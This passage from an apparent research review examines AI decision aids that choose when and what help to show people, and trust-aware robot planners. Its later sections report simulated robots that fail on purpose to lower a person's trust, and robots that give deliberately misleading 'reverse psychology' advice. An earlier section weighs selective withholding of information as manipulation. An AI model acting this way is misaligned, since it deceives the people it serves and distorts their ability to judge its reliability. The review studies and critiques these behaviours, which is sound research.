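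In this setting, highlighting the same features every time works badly even if the person learns nothing from one case to the next. Guo and Spiess simulated the method on about 1,500 homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area. Choosing up to ten features separately for each home cut the error by more than half compared with always highlighting the same ones. Their algorithm picks out surprising features, such as one that is unusual for an otherwise ordinary house. Showing ten well-chosen features led to better judgments than showing all 43, because extra information can mislead someone who combines it imperfectly.

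An AI adviser may vary the information it shows for two separate reasons, to teach the user or to suit the current case. A one-step policy, which considers only the current interaction, can suit its advice to the case. So an experiment finding that varied advice works better than constant advice would not be enough to show that planning across interactions helps.

Guo and Spiess also consider what users infer from the algorithm's choice of which facts to highlight. A naive user takes the highlighted facts at face value and assumes the rest are average. A sophisticated user reasons that the algorithm would have pointed out anything alarming, so the omitted facts are probably unremarkable. A policy designed for sophisticated users can perform arbitrarily badly with naive ones, which is a reason to design for naive users.

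Noti and colleagues' doctor is naive in this sense. Their algorithm chooses without using any information about the patient, so its choice reveals nothing about the patient, though it may reveal something about the tests. A doctor who notices that the aid never recommends test 1 could conclude that the test matters less than they thought, and so form a more accurate view of it without using the test. Noti and colleagues leave to later work this kind of user, who knows that the algorithm is optimising and responds strategically.

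### Whether people learn the right weights

The argument for teaching depends on doctors getting closer to the truth as they use information. Surveys of practising doctors give some reason to doubt this. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* reports that 553 primary-care practitioners overestimated the probability of disease both before and after a test result. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, 414 family physicians in Istanbul did the same in all six scenarios, which included pneumonia and breast cancer screening.

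These findings support the model's starting point, that doctors' beliefs about tests can be far from the truth. They fit less well with its assumption that experience removes the errors, since these doctors already use such tests in their work. The surveys did not follow anyone over time, so they cannot show how fast doctors learn or whether an aid could speed it up. Doctors often never find out whether a diagnosis was right, which probably makes learning harder. *Human curriculum learning of a cue combination task* points to a more basic gap: researchers know a good deal about how people combine several sources of evidence but very little about how they learn how much weight each one deserves.

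People can also learn the wrong thing. Glickman and Sharot's participants took on the bias of the network that advised them. Noti and colleagues' algorithm avoids this danger because it never offers an opinion the doctor could copy. In their model, they simply assume that the doctor learns from the truth.

If the user never fully learns the correct weights, teaching helps less and may not help at all. Suppose the doctor in the three-test example never lowers their weight for test 1 below 0.6. The remaining divergence is then 0.09, equal to the test's informativeness, so even a fully trained doctor gains nothing from seeing the test. Later decisions would not make up for the early errors at any discount factor.

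Noti and colleagues report no experiment with people. They cite one by Buçinca and colleagues (2024) that applied reinforcement learning to repeated decisions with algorithmic advice. In reinforcement learning, a program uses rewards to learn which action to take in each situation.

### When the algorithm misjudges the doctor

The algorithm also needs to know the doctor's weights and speed of learning. Noti and colleagues show that mistakes about these do limited damage, because the algorithm does not make the prediction. A mistake matters only if it changes which tests the doctor sees. If the algorithm misjudges the doctor's weight for a test by ε, its estimate of the test's value for a single decision is off by at most

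2ε × |a − h| + ε².

The resulting loss cannot exceed the sum of such margins over the tests that it wrongly included or left out.

In the three-test example with a single decision, the doctor actually gives test 1 a weight of 0.8. If the algorithm estimates the weight at 0.7, it still leaves the test out and the error doesn't change. If it estimates 0.55, it includes the test, and the error rises from 0.0925 to 0.2525. This increase has an upper limit, but it happens in one jump and can be large compared with the error that would otherwise remain.

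Overestimating how fast people learn can also increase error. Suppose γ is 0.8 and the algorithm is designed on the assumption that the doctor learns a test in one use, when each use removes only a tenth of the gap. It will show all three tests, and the total discounted error will be about 57% higher than with tests 2 and 3. In Noti and colleagues' bound, a mistake about learning speed is multiplied by the initial divergence, so it does the most harm with the people who have the most to learn. Guan and colleagues found much less sensitivity to such mistakes in their two-test example, where γ was 0.99. Misjudging learning speed by 50% reduced performance by only 1.5%, while an equally large mistake about how the doctor infers one result from another reduced it by 19%.

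Squared error and a linear outcome also make the effects of small misjudgments look smoother than they would be in practice, because many medical decisions are yes or no. A doctor who overrates a test may still decide correctly for most patients and go wrong only on borderline ones, so the harm from a bad belief and the benefit of correcting it both depend on how many patients are borderline.

### Simplifying or manipulating

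The model gives the algorithm more control than most advisers have, because the doctor uses exactly the recommended tests. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's work, by contrast, allows for partial adherence. The assumption of full adherence matters a great deal in the three-test example, where a one-step policy withholds the test the doctor trusts most. A real doctor would probably order that test anyway. They would then make the early errors and learn from them under either policy, and most of the difference between the two policies would disappear.

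The algorithm also cannot explain. If it could, it could give the doctor a weight of about 0.3 for test 1, or show its own prediction next to the results. If the doctor believed it, the algorithm would not have to trade early errors for later gains. The trade-off between informativeness and divergence is therefore strongest where explanations fail and people have to learn by practice.

Noti and colleagues ask when simplifying becomes manipulation. Leaving out a test that the doctor would misread can look like sensible simplification, because everything the doctor sees is true and the algorithm and the doctor share the aim of an accurate prediction. But the algorithm omits the test because of a belief it attributes to the doctor, without disclosing this, so the belief goes uncorrected. Noti and colleagues see a sharper form of the problem in yes-or-no decisions, where an algorithm might select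 information to push a person's estimate past the point where the decision changes.

Such pushing is easier in Guo and Spiess's setting because their algorithm knows the facts of the case before it chooses which features to highlight. They argue that highlighting real features is safer than a written summary, which may contain falsehoods, but acknowledge that a designer with different aims could still deceive people by not highlighting what matters most.

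One of these worries is smaller when the algorithm plans for many interactions with the same doctor. It then has less incentive to withhold a useful test from a doctor who misreads it, because more later patients benefit if the doctor learns to read it. But the earliest patients get worse predictions while the doctor learns. In the example, the first patient's expected error rises from 0.0925 to 0.2525 so that later patients can have better predictions, and the objective counts this as a gain whether or not the first patient would agree to it.

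## Learned policies for when and how to help, tested on people

The theory of teaching through test selection assumes that people learn from what an adviser shows them, and the simulations of engagement assume that needless help makes people stop listening. A designer can avoid such assumptions by recording how real people respond to different kinds of help and learning a policy from the records. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) did this in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* and tested the resulting policies on 1,280 new participants. They distrusted simulated users because earlier assumptions about people had failed. For example, researchers had expected explanations to help people judge when to rely on an AI, but explanations generally do not. The work has since appeared in *ACM Transactions on Computer-Human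 Interaction*, according to AlphaGalileo's press release *AI Recommendations*.

### An exercise task with four kinds of help

Participants chose which of two sets of exercises better suited a fictional person. One, Daniel, is a 31-year-old cook who wants to become more flexible and lose weight. One set for him is pilates, tai chi and yoga, and the other is running, dancing and rope skipping. An expert in kinesiology, the study of human movement, chose the exercises and decided which answers were correct. The correct answer to each question depended on one of four concepts: intensity, the person's goal, a medical condition or safety.

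There was no real AI behind the suggestions. The researchers prepared them and made about a quarter of them wrong. The explanations were always true, but those for wrong suggestions were beside the point, such as that running lets the person exercise as intensely as they can. On each question, the system could offer one of four kinds of help:

- no help;
- an explanation without a recommendation;
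- a recommendation with an explanation;
- a button that showed the recommendation and explanation on demand.

An explanation alone leaves people to draw the conclusion themselves, and they may learn more by doing so. Whether they make that effort may depend on their need for cognition, a stable personality trait that describes how inclined someone is to think hard when they don't have to. Buçinca and colleagues measured this trait with four questions and split people at the median into low and high groups.

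The system chose the kind of help from five facts about the situation.

| Feature of the state | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Person's need for cognition | Low or high |
| Concept the question turns on | Four concepts |
| AI's suggestion on this question | Right or wrong |
| Person's accuracy so far on this concept | Below 60%, or higher |
| Person's score on three unaided questions at the start | Low or high |

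This gives 4 × 2⁴ = 64 states. Help can change only the person's accuracy so far, so that is the only part of the human state the system could plan for. It is a rough measure of knowledge because it includes questions the person answered with help. Someone who has simply followed several good recommendations will look knowledgeable.

### Learning a policy from 142 people

To collect data, Buçinca and colleagues had 142 people answer 24 questions in two blocks of 12, with randomly chosen kinds of help. The participants took tests without help before, between and after the blocks. Within a block, each person received the same kind of help on every question about a given concept, so the next test could measure what they had learned from that kind of help.

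The reward for each decision combined two results. Let p be 1 if the person answered the current question correctly and 0 if not, and let d be the same for a later unaided question on the same concept. With w as the weight on learning, the reward is

r = (1 − w) × p + w × d.

The researchers had the complete records, so they could credit each instance of help with the later test result. Learning a policy from stored records is called offline reinforcement learning.

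They used a method called Q-learning, which keeps a table with a value Q(s, a) for every state s and kind of help a. For each recorded decision, it moves the value a small step α towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state s′:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

After 200 passes through the data, the policy gives the kind of help with the highest value in each state. When γ is 0, the next state doesn't affect the values, and each value settles near the average reward that followed that kind of help in that state.

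Buçinca and colleagues learned three policies this way.

| Policy | Weight on learning (w) | Discount factor (γ) | What it tries to increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 | 0 | Correct answers now |
| Learning | 1 | 0.99 | Correct answers on later unaided tests |
| Combined | 0.5 | 0 | Both, with equal weight |

The data set is small for this purpose. The 142 people made 3,408 decisions in the two blocks, or about 13 for each of the 256 combinations of state and help. The average is below seven where the AI was wrong. There is even less evidence about learning, because the tests after the two blocks produced only 852 answers, and someone who knew nothing would get about half of them right by guessing.

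The accuracy policy nevertheless learned a sensible pattern. When the AI was right, it mostly showed a recommendation with an explanation, or an explanation alone. When the AI was wrong, it mostly gave people high in need for cognition no help, and gave people low in it either no help or the button. Button use accounts for this difference. For people low in need for cognition, the button was close to no help, because they pressed it only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for people high in it.

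The learning policy gave explanations alone more often to people low in need for cognition. It gave much the same help whether the AI was right or wrong, probably because even a wrong suggestion came with a true fact about exercise. Outside the experiment, wrong suggestions may come with false reasons. A policy that gives the same help either way could then teach people mistakes, since people can adopt an aid's errors, as Vicente and Matute's participants did.

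### More correct decisions

In the first evaluation, 316 people answered 21 questions with the accuracy policy, the learning policy or a fixed policy that always showed a recommendation with an explanation. The accuracy policy led to more correct answers than the fixed policy, both for people low in need for cognition (p = 0.01) and for people high in it (p = 0.0003). Buçinca and colleagues give no standardised effect sizes, but a rough conversion from their test statistics suggests substantial improvements of about 0.5 and 0.7 standard deviations, respectively.

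In the second evaluation, 964 participants answered 15 questions with help. It added the combined policy and two more baselines, one that always showed an explanation alone and one that picked the kind of help at random. In both groups, the accuracy policy again beat the fixed policies and also beat random help. Variety alone cannot explain the improvement, because random help was just as varied.

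In some cases, people and the AI together did better than either alone. In the first evaluation, people high in need for cognition reached 75% with the accuracy policy, compared with 59% for people alone and 71.4% for the AI alone. In the second evaluation, people low in need for cognition reached 77%, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone.

These gains depended on the researchers telling the system, on every question, whether the AI's suggestion was right, which is information a real aid would not have. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic and say it removed a source of confusion from the experiment. But because there were only two possible answers, this information also revealed the right one, so the system could have recommended the correct set every time. AlphaGalileo describes the system as using the AI model's confidence, which is much weaker information than the preprint's experiments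 used.

Even with perfect information about errors, the gain was limited. If people had followed every correct suggestion and answered the remaining questions as well as they did alone, the group that reached 75% would have reached

0.714 + 0.286 × 0.59 = 0.88, or 88%.

The policy controlled what people saw, but they still had to decide whether to believe it, and evidently they did not always act on good help.

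Hiding wrong suggestions also makes an aid look more accurate than it is. In the first evaluation, people high in need for cognition trusted the AI significantly more under the accuracy policy than when they always saw its recommendations. The AI was equally accurate in both conditions, but the suggestions people saw were more reliable under the accuracy policy. The larger evaluation found no significant effect of the policies on trust.

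### Little gain in learning

The case for planning depends on the tests people took without AI help. In the first evaluation, people low in need for cognition scored higher on the final test with the learning policy than with the accuracy policy (p = 0.02). By the same rough conversion, the difference was nearly 0.5 standard deviations. People high in need for cognition showed no such difference, and neither group showed one in the larger evaluation.

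The one positive result may also have less to do with good teaching than it seems. Among people low in need for cognition, the learning policy did no better than always showing a recommendation with an explanation (a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.34 to 0.48). These people may have learned less than usual under the accuracy policy, because it withheld help when the AI was wrong, including some true explanations.

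For the larger evaluation, Buçinca and colleagues report the differences between the groups' test scores in standard deviations. In the table, positive numbers mean that people learned more with the learning policy, and brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Learning policy compared with | High need for cognition | Low need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Always a recommendation with an explanation | −0.18 (−0.48 to 0.11) | 0.19 (−0.15 to 0.54) |
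| Always an explanation alone | −0.07 (−0.37 to 0.22) | −0.22 (−0.55 to 0.12) |
| Random help | −0.29 (−0.58 to 0.01) | −0.02 (−0.36 to 0.31) |
| Combined policy | −0.27 (−0.56 to 0.02) | 0.04 (−0.29 to 0.37) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but for people high in need for cognition, all four estimates go against the learning policy. It came close to doing significantly worse than random help. For people low in need for cognition, the intervals are wide enough to include a modest benefit. The larger evaluation had 15 questions instead of 21, which gave people fewer chances to learn, and Buçinca and colleagues suggest that this weakened the effect. They also point out that the explanations taught facts about exercise, while the questions required people to weigh a person's goals against their preferences.

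In the larger evaluation, both groups made significantly fewer correct decisions with the learning policy than with the accuracy policy. A designer might accept worse decisions now if people later made better ones on their own, but this experiment found no reliable improvement of that kind.

A simple rule, always giving an explanation without a recommendation, produced the clearest evidence of learning in the larger evaluation. Under this rule, people low in need for cognition learned more than when they always received both (p = 0.04), but they also made more mistakes when the AI was wrong (p = 0.04). Buçinca and colleagues call such mistakes over-reliance and argue that people can think hard about an explanation and still be misled by it. Their measure also includes mistakes that people would have made without help.

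### Why the experiment does not isolate planning

The accuracy and learning policies differ in both their reward and their discount factor. If people learn more with one policy, the cause could be planning across questions or the reward for later test results. To separate these causes, an experimenter would have to change only the discount factor.

The combined policy comes closest to such a test. With γ at 0, it is formally a one-step policy, but half its reward comes from later test results. The researchers accounted for later effects through the reward, much as Oralytics does through a penalty. In the larger evaluation, the combined policy did about as well as the accuracy policy on immediate decisions and no worse than the learning policy on the tests. This suggests that a high discount factor was unnecessary, although the comparison is imperfect because the combined and learning policies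 also weighted learning differently.

The high discount factor, γ, may have changed little. In the Q-learning formula, γ multiplies the value of the next state, so it affects the choice of help only if help changes that state. The state records a person's accuracy only for the concept in the current question. In the training data, each block had four questions on each of three concepts in random order, so the next question in the block was about the same concept only 3 times in 11. The rest of the time, the next state did not reflect the effect of the help, so the γ term would be the same on average for every kind of help and would add noise to the estimates without making the policy take more account of later effects.

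A fairer test of planning would use a state that tracks what the person knows about all the concepts at once. The planner could then use the fact that someone had mastered safety but still misunderstood intensity, for example. But adding facts to the state would leave fewer records for each combination of facts, and 142 people already provided very few.

The larger evaluation was also short. It took people a median of about 14 minutes, and the final test came directly after the questions with help. It could detect whether people remembered a fact about pilates for a few minutes, but not whether months of explanations would preserve a professional's skill or whether people would tire of having to work out the answers. Planning should matter most over months, when small changes in a person have time to accumulate.

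### One-step policies that select

Other researchers have built aids that choose when to help without looking ahead. Noti and Chen (2023), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, designed an aid that gives advice only when it predicts that the advice will improve the person's decision. According to Buçinca and colleagues, their study found that people with this aid outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. Noti and Chen also report that people learned more, although the aid does not plan for learning. People may learn more when they get help only where they need it and handle the other cases themselves. A gain in learning does not by itself show that an aid planned for it.

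*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of help as a contextual bandit, without planning across cases. Its tool, Modiste, starts with no information about a person and learns which form of support suits them in each kind of case. Modiste's choices change over time as its estimates improve, which an observer might mistake for planning. Buçinca and colleagues personalise less, placing everyone in one of two groups, but their policy can be useful from the first question, whereas Modiste needs some of a person's decisions to learn what works.

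Buçinca and colleagues' results suggest that the case matters more than personality for immediate accuracy. To check whether need for cognition affected the learned policies, they retrained the policies 1,000 times with people randomly assigned to the two groups. The policies for improving people's learning differed between the real groups more than chance would explain (p = 0.002), but the policies for accuracy did not clearly differ (p = 0.10). Most of the benefit for accuracy probably came from knowing when the AI was wrong.

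Buçinca and colleagues warn that this kind of personalisation could also let employers discriminate against workers based on records of their skill or motivation to think. They argue that users should decide what the system tracks and what it tries to improve. That choice matters in practice because a policy that aims to help people learn can lower the quality of their work while they learn.

### Selecting help without knowing whether the AI is right

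A more realistic test requires a policy that has to predict when help will be useful. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, provide one. Their policy decides whether to show people a machine-learning model's prediction, and it can do so for only a limited share of cases, called the budget. For each case x, it estimates the value of information:

value(x) = chance of error without help − chance of error with help.

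The best policy gives help on the cases where it has the highest value until the budget runs out, and never where the value is negative. If people misjudge one kind of email 40% of the time alone and 15% of the time with the model's prediction, the value of help is 0.25. If they misjudge another kind 10% of the time alone and 20% with the prediction, the value is −0.10, and the policy should withhold the prediction even if there is budget left.

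This is a one-step rule. The method assumes that what a person does in a case depends only on the information shown in that case, so it leaves out the fatigue and changing trust that a planner is meant to manage.

Giacchetta and colleagues first tested the policy on decisions that people had made in earlier studies. When people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent ones, help lowered average accuracy from about 79% to 76%. Showing help selectively, with a budget of 30%, raised accuracy to about 81%. When people classified blurry images, help raised accuracy from about 77% to 85%. Because help was usually valuable on this task, showing it selectively added little, reaching about 86% at best. On the emails, a rule that showed help whenever a case was difficult for the model never did better than showing no help, because help does not necessarily improve a person's answer in difficult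 cases.

They then ran two experiments with 545 new participants in all. Each person classified 20 emails or 20 images. In one condition the policy decided when to show help, and in the other people could request it. Help was limited to six or 14 cases.

| | Policy chose when to help | People asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Images: accuracy | 80% | 77% |
| Images: adherence | 91% | 93% |
| Emails: accuracy | 82% | 83% |
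| Emails: adherence | 85% | 96% |

Adherence here is the share of cases in which a person who received help gave an answer that matched it. The policy improved accuracy on images (p = 0.025) but made no detectable difference on emails. On emails, people followed the policy's help significantly less often than help they had requested. If the model's prediction had replaced the person's answer whenever the policy showed that prediction, accuracy on emails would have been 85%, three points higher than the actual figure.

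Giacchetta and colleagues suggest that people may value information more when they have chosen to see it. Their figures do not establish this, because people usually ask for help when they are unsure, and unsure people are more likely to accept an answer. Some people who received help without asking were already confident in a different answer. Researchers could instead let everyone request help, then decide at random who receives it, whether or not they asked. Comparing people who were equally unsure would show whether asking itself makes a difference.

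If an aid gives help only on request, people who ask may often follow its advice, but others who would have benefited may never see it. In Buçinca and colleagues' data, people low in need for cognition pressed the help button about a fifth of the time.

### Selectivity or foresight

All the reliable gains in accuracy in these experiments came from policies with a discount factor of 0, which consider only the current decision. They improved decisions by giving people help where it was useful and withholding it where it would mislead. The evidence for planning ahead is much weaker. It consists of one significant result on learning, found in one of two groups, and a larger study did not repeat it. Policies with a discount factor of 0 also have an easier task, since they can learn from whether each answer was right, while a policy meant to improve people's learning must detect small changes in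 their answers to a few later test questions.

Planning could still be valuable for real users. Buçinca and colleagues' state representation barely allowed the system to plan, and Giacchetta and colleagues' method assumes that there is nothing to plan for. Neither experiment lasted long enough for people to become bored with the aid, dependent on it or much better at the task.

A direct test would compare two policies that differ only in the discount factor γ, with one set to 0 and the other near 1. Both would have the same kinds of help, information and reward, and neither should have advance information about whether the AI is right. A third group should receive the same mixture of help at random times, as in a test of Oralytics. Participants would need to use the aid for weeks, then take a test without it some time after they stop using it.

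## Advice that tries to steer trust

In Buçinca and colleagues' first evaluation, some people came to trust the AI more as a side effect of the accuracy policy hiding the AI's wrong suggestions. Other systems deal with trust directly, by changing the advice when trust is very low or very high, or by planning actions that will raise or lower it.

### Responding to present trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested an aid that responds to how much its user currently trusts it. On each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer with a confidence figure, and could revise their own. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. People recruited online chose between two answers to school science questions, and doctors chose among four diagnoses. The researchers simulated the AI to control its accuracy, which was 71%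 in a well-calibrated version and 64% in an overconfident one. The doctors used only the well-calibrated version.

The trust people reported after one problem predicted whether they accepted advice on the next. Doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. These are correlations across many people, so low trust may not have caused all the rejections. A doctor who is very confident in their own judgment might both report low trust and reject advice.

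Srinivasan and Thomason used these results to set two thresholds.

| Reported trust | What the aid adds to its answer | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | A short explanation of why the answer is right | Under-reliance |
| 5 to 8 | Nothing | None |
| Above 8 | A reason why the answer might be wrong | Over-reliance |

The researchers tested each kind of explanation with 30 people per group on the science questions and 20 doctors per group on the diagnoses. When trust was low, supporting explanations reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31% and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 10% to 19%. When trust was high, counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%. These accuracy figures cover only problems on which the person had first disagreed with the AI, so the improvement across all decisions was smaller.

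A further experiment used a language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, instead of the simulated AI. Thirty people received both kinds of explanation at the appropriate times, and another 30 received only the model's answers and confidence.

| Measure | No explanations | Explanations chosen by trust |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance when trust was below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Over-reliance when trust was above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |
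| Accuracy when trust was below 5 or above 8 | 58.4% | 67.8% |

These comparisons are weakened because once explanations affect people's trust, the moments of low trust in one group no longer match those in the other. Comparing all disagreements avoids this problem. That comparison also favoured the adaptive aid in the tests of supporting explanations, but Srinivasan and Thomason did not test it for statistical significance. The samples were also small when they averaged results person by person, since most conditions had fewer than ten people with enough decisions at low or high trust.

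Showing explanations all the time worked less well than showing them at selected moments, and it made doctors' decisions worse. This suggests that selecting the moments helped, but people may also pay more attention to explanations that are rare. A comparison group that saw equally few explanations at random moments would distinguish these two effects. Part of the benefit may also come from slowing people down, because making them wait ten seconds before finalising their answer when trust was high reduced over-reliance without any explanation.

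The aid selects the help for the next decision based on the latest trust rating. It does not plan, because it does not predict how that help will affect trust later. It also does not compare trust with its own reliability, so a rating of 9 triggers a counter-explanation even if the aid is nearly always right. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may be desirable in that case.

This approach also needs people to rate their trust after every decision. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from earlier decisions and their results instead, but the best of their five methods correlated at only 0.51 with people's ratings. All five were poor at detecting moments of low or high trust. Planners that have to infer trust from behaviour face the same difficulty.

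### Planning with trust as a hidden state

A planner can treat trust as the hidden part of a POMDP. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) describes a decision aid that does this. It infers trust and workload from whether people comply and how fast they respond, then adjusts how much information it shows them. The best-known test with people involves a robot's actions instead of advice. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues had a person and a robot clear three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the robot reached for an object, the person could let it continue or step in and move the object themselves.

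| What happens | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| The person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Their model, the trust-POMDP, combines the objects still on the table with the person's hidden trust on a scale from 1 to 7. Successes tend to raise trust and failures lower it, while an intervention leaves it unchanged or slightly lower. Trust in turn affects b, the probability the person gives to the robot succeeding with an object. The chance that the person lets the robot continue is

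S(b × reward for success + (1 − b) × reward for failure), where S(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

For the glass, the expression in brackets is 12b − 9. Someone who gives the robot a 60% chance of success lets it continue 14% of the time, and someone who gives it a 90% chance does so 86% of the time. With the bottle, failure carries no penalty, so even a distrustful person has little reason to step in.

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues estimated the model from 222 people's behaviour and trust ratings. The planner, which used a discount factor of 0.99, moved the bottles first, which built trust, and the glass last. The comparison robot moved the glass first, then the can, then the bottles.

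In an online experiment with 201 people who watched videos of the robot, teams with the planner earned significantly more (p = 0.006), a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations when estimated from the test statistic. People in these teams stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. The planner also did better among 20 people working with a real robot (p = 0.004). Nobody in its group stepped in for the can, and people stepped in 71% less often for the glass. Average trust over the task did not differ significantly between the groups, so the planner seems to have gained mainly by attempting the risky objects when trust was higher.

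The comparison robot, which Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues call "myopic", had a discount factor above 0. It maximised the same long-run reward as the other robot, but its model assumed that people's behaviour never changes. Under that assumption, the order of the objects matters only through discounting, so the robot takes the most valuable one first. The experiment therefore shows the value of taking into account that successes make people less likely to step in, but it does not show that the robot had to estimate each person's trust, because a fixed rule to move the safest objects first would have produced the same order.

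### Failing on purpose

The robot never failed in these experiments, so more trust was always better. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues then simulated a robot that would drop the glass 90% of the time. They also allowed it to fail on purpose and lowered the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3.

This robot reached for the can first to find out how much the person trusted it. If the person let it continue, the robot inferred that trust was high and deliberately failed with the bottles, so that the person would step in when it reached for the glass. Letting the robot try the glass yields an average reward of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8, while failing with all three bottles loses at most 0.9. Ignoring discounting, failing deliberately increases the expected reward if it makes the person more likely to step in at the glass by more than about 12 percentage points.

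A robot that maximised trust instead of reward tried the glass first, while trust was still low and the person was likely to step in before seeing the robot fail. Over 10,000 simulated runs, its average reward was −1.65, compared with −1.36 for the robot that maximised reward.

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues describe the deliberate failures as calibrating trust to the robot's abilities. This is true for the glass, but the person also wrongly learns that the robot cannot handle bottles. The model has a single level of trust for the whole robot, so it cannot represent someone who rightly trusts the robot with bottles but not with glasses. The simulated robot also could not speak, whereas a decision aid could tell its user which cases it often gets wrong.

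### A planner that acts like a one-step policy

Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) tested another trust planner with people in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*. A simulated robot collected objects from grocery shelves while a person supervised. On each trial, the robot could try to take the object or ask the person to do it by remote control. If it tried, the person could still interrupt. The team earned 3 points if the robot succeeded, 1 if it asked for help and none if the person interrupted, and lost 4 if the robot failed. The robot succeeded 97% of the time when the path to the object was clear and 75% of the time when something was in the way.

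The researchers estimated a model with two levels of trust from the behaviour of 33 people. When an object was blocked, people let the robot try 94% of the time if their trust was high and 43% if it was low. The planner, again with a discount factor of 0.99, never asked for help with unblocked objects. It asked for help with blocked objects unless the probability of high trust exceeded about 0.73.

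In the second experiment, 18 people each completed 40 trials with this robot and 40 with one that ignored trust and never asked for help. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the other (p = 0.0007). People also reported higher trust after working with the trust-aware robot (p = 0.03).

A short calculation, which is not Mangalindan and colleagues' own, shows that looking ahead added nothing here. If the person lets the robot try a blocked object, the team earns 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average. Asking for help earns 1. For the current trial alone, trying is therefore better if the person will allow it with a probability above 0.8. Let q be the probability that trust is high. The condition is

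0.94q + 0.43(1 − q) > 0.8, which gives q > 0.73.

This is the threshold the planner uses, so a one-step policy with the same estimate of trust would make the same choices. The improvement must therefore come from responding to trust, not from planning to change it.

The improvement is also larger than the model predicts. By the researchers' estimates, the robot that never asks should average about 76 points over 40 trials, while the planner could not average more than about 79 even if trust were always high. Chance differences in how often the robot succeeded may have widened the observed gap, or people may have reacted to requests for help in ways the model does not capture. In the model, asking for help with a blocked object restores trust with an estimated probability of 0.13, but the uncertainty is 0.17, so the true effect could be zero.

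*Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024) reports a related experiment in which the supervisor had a second task to do at the same time. The planner estimated trust and engagement from behaviour, and people interrupted it 16 times in total, compared with 23 times for a robot that always attempted the task. That comparison robot also ignored trust, so the result again does not separate the effect of planning ahead from the effect of responding to current trust.

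### Advice that the person should reject

In the grocery task, the robot could respond to low trust only by asking for help. A robot that gives recommendations has another option, which *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) studies in simulation. In the simulation, a robot and a person search a series of sites for threats. The robot scans each site first and recommends whether the person should put on heavy protective gear, which takes time but prevents injury.

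Suppose that people who distrust the robot do the opposite of what it recommends. The simulation counts health loss in full and time at a fifth of its value. With these weights, a person without gear loses 110 points at a site if there is a threat and 6 if there is none. A person with gear loses 61 points if there is a threat and 50 if there is none. If the chance of a threat is 6%, the average loss is 12.2 points without gear and 50.7 with it, so the person should go without.

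Trust in this model is the probability that the person follows the recommendation. With trust at 0.3, the expected costs are as follows.

| Recommendation | Cost if followed (30%) | Cost if the person does the opposite (70%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go without gear | 12.2 | 50.7 | 39.1 |
| Wear gear | 50.7 | 12.2 | 23.8 |

The robot saves 15.4 points by recommending gear that its information shows to be unnecessary. It has exactly the same goal as the person, but its objective favours misleading advice whenever trust is below 0.5. A one-step policy would also give misleading advice, and in the simulations the robot still gave reversed advice at the last site, when there were no later sites to plan for.

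Planning adds an incentive to lower trust. The model has two totals, one for good experiences and one for bad, and trust is the good total's share of their sum. Good advice adds 10 to the good total, and bad advice adds 20 to the bad one. Suppose both totals are 50. The person is equally likely to follow or reject either recommendation, so both have the same expected cost at the current site. But good advice would raise trust to 60/110, or 0.55, while bad advice would lower it to 50/120, or 0.42. Because 0.42 is further from 0.5, the robot could better predict the person's next choice after bad advice. This would save it about 1.3 points on average at another site with the same 6% risk. A planner therefore gives bad advice to someone whose trust is exactly neutral, and sometimes to someone whose trust is slightly higher.

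These results depend on the assumption that people do the opposite of what a distrusted robot recommends. Guo, Shi and Yang also modelled people who ignore a robot they distrust and use their own judgment. Misleading such people brings no benefit, so the planner always gave its real recommendation. The researchers cite evidence that people use reverse psychology on each other, but they did not test whether people do the opposite of what a robot recommends. In the rock–paper–scissors experiment, players who rejected advice kept their own first choice, which is closer to ignoring the adviser.

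A wrong assumption leads to worse totals. The table shows the average total over 15 sites for a robot with accurate sensors when trust starts at 0.33. Totals closer to zero are better.

| What the robot assumes about distrustful people | They really do the opposite | They really use their own judgment |
|---|---|---|
| They do the opposite | −768 | −809 |
| They use their own judgment | −878 | −711 |

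Straight advice loses 110 points if distrustful people are contrary and gains 98 if they are not. A designer who doesn't know which is true therefore has little to gain on average from misleading people, even setting honesty aside. Trust also ended at about 0.22 with misleading advice, compared with 0.48 with straight advice.

### Adding a reward for trust

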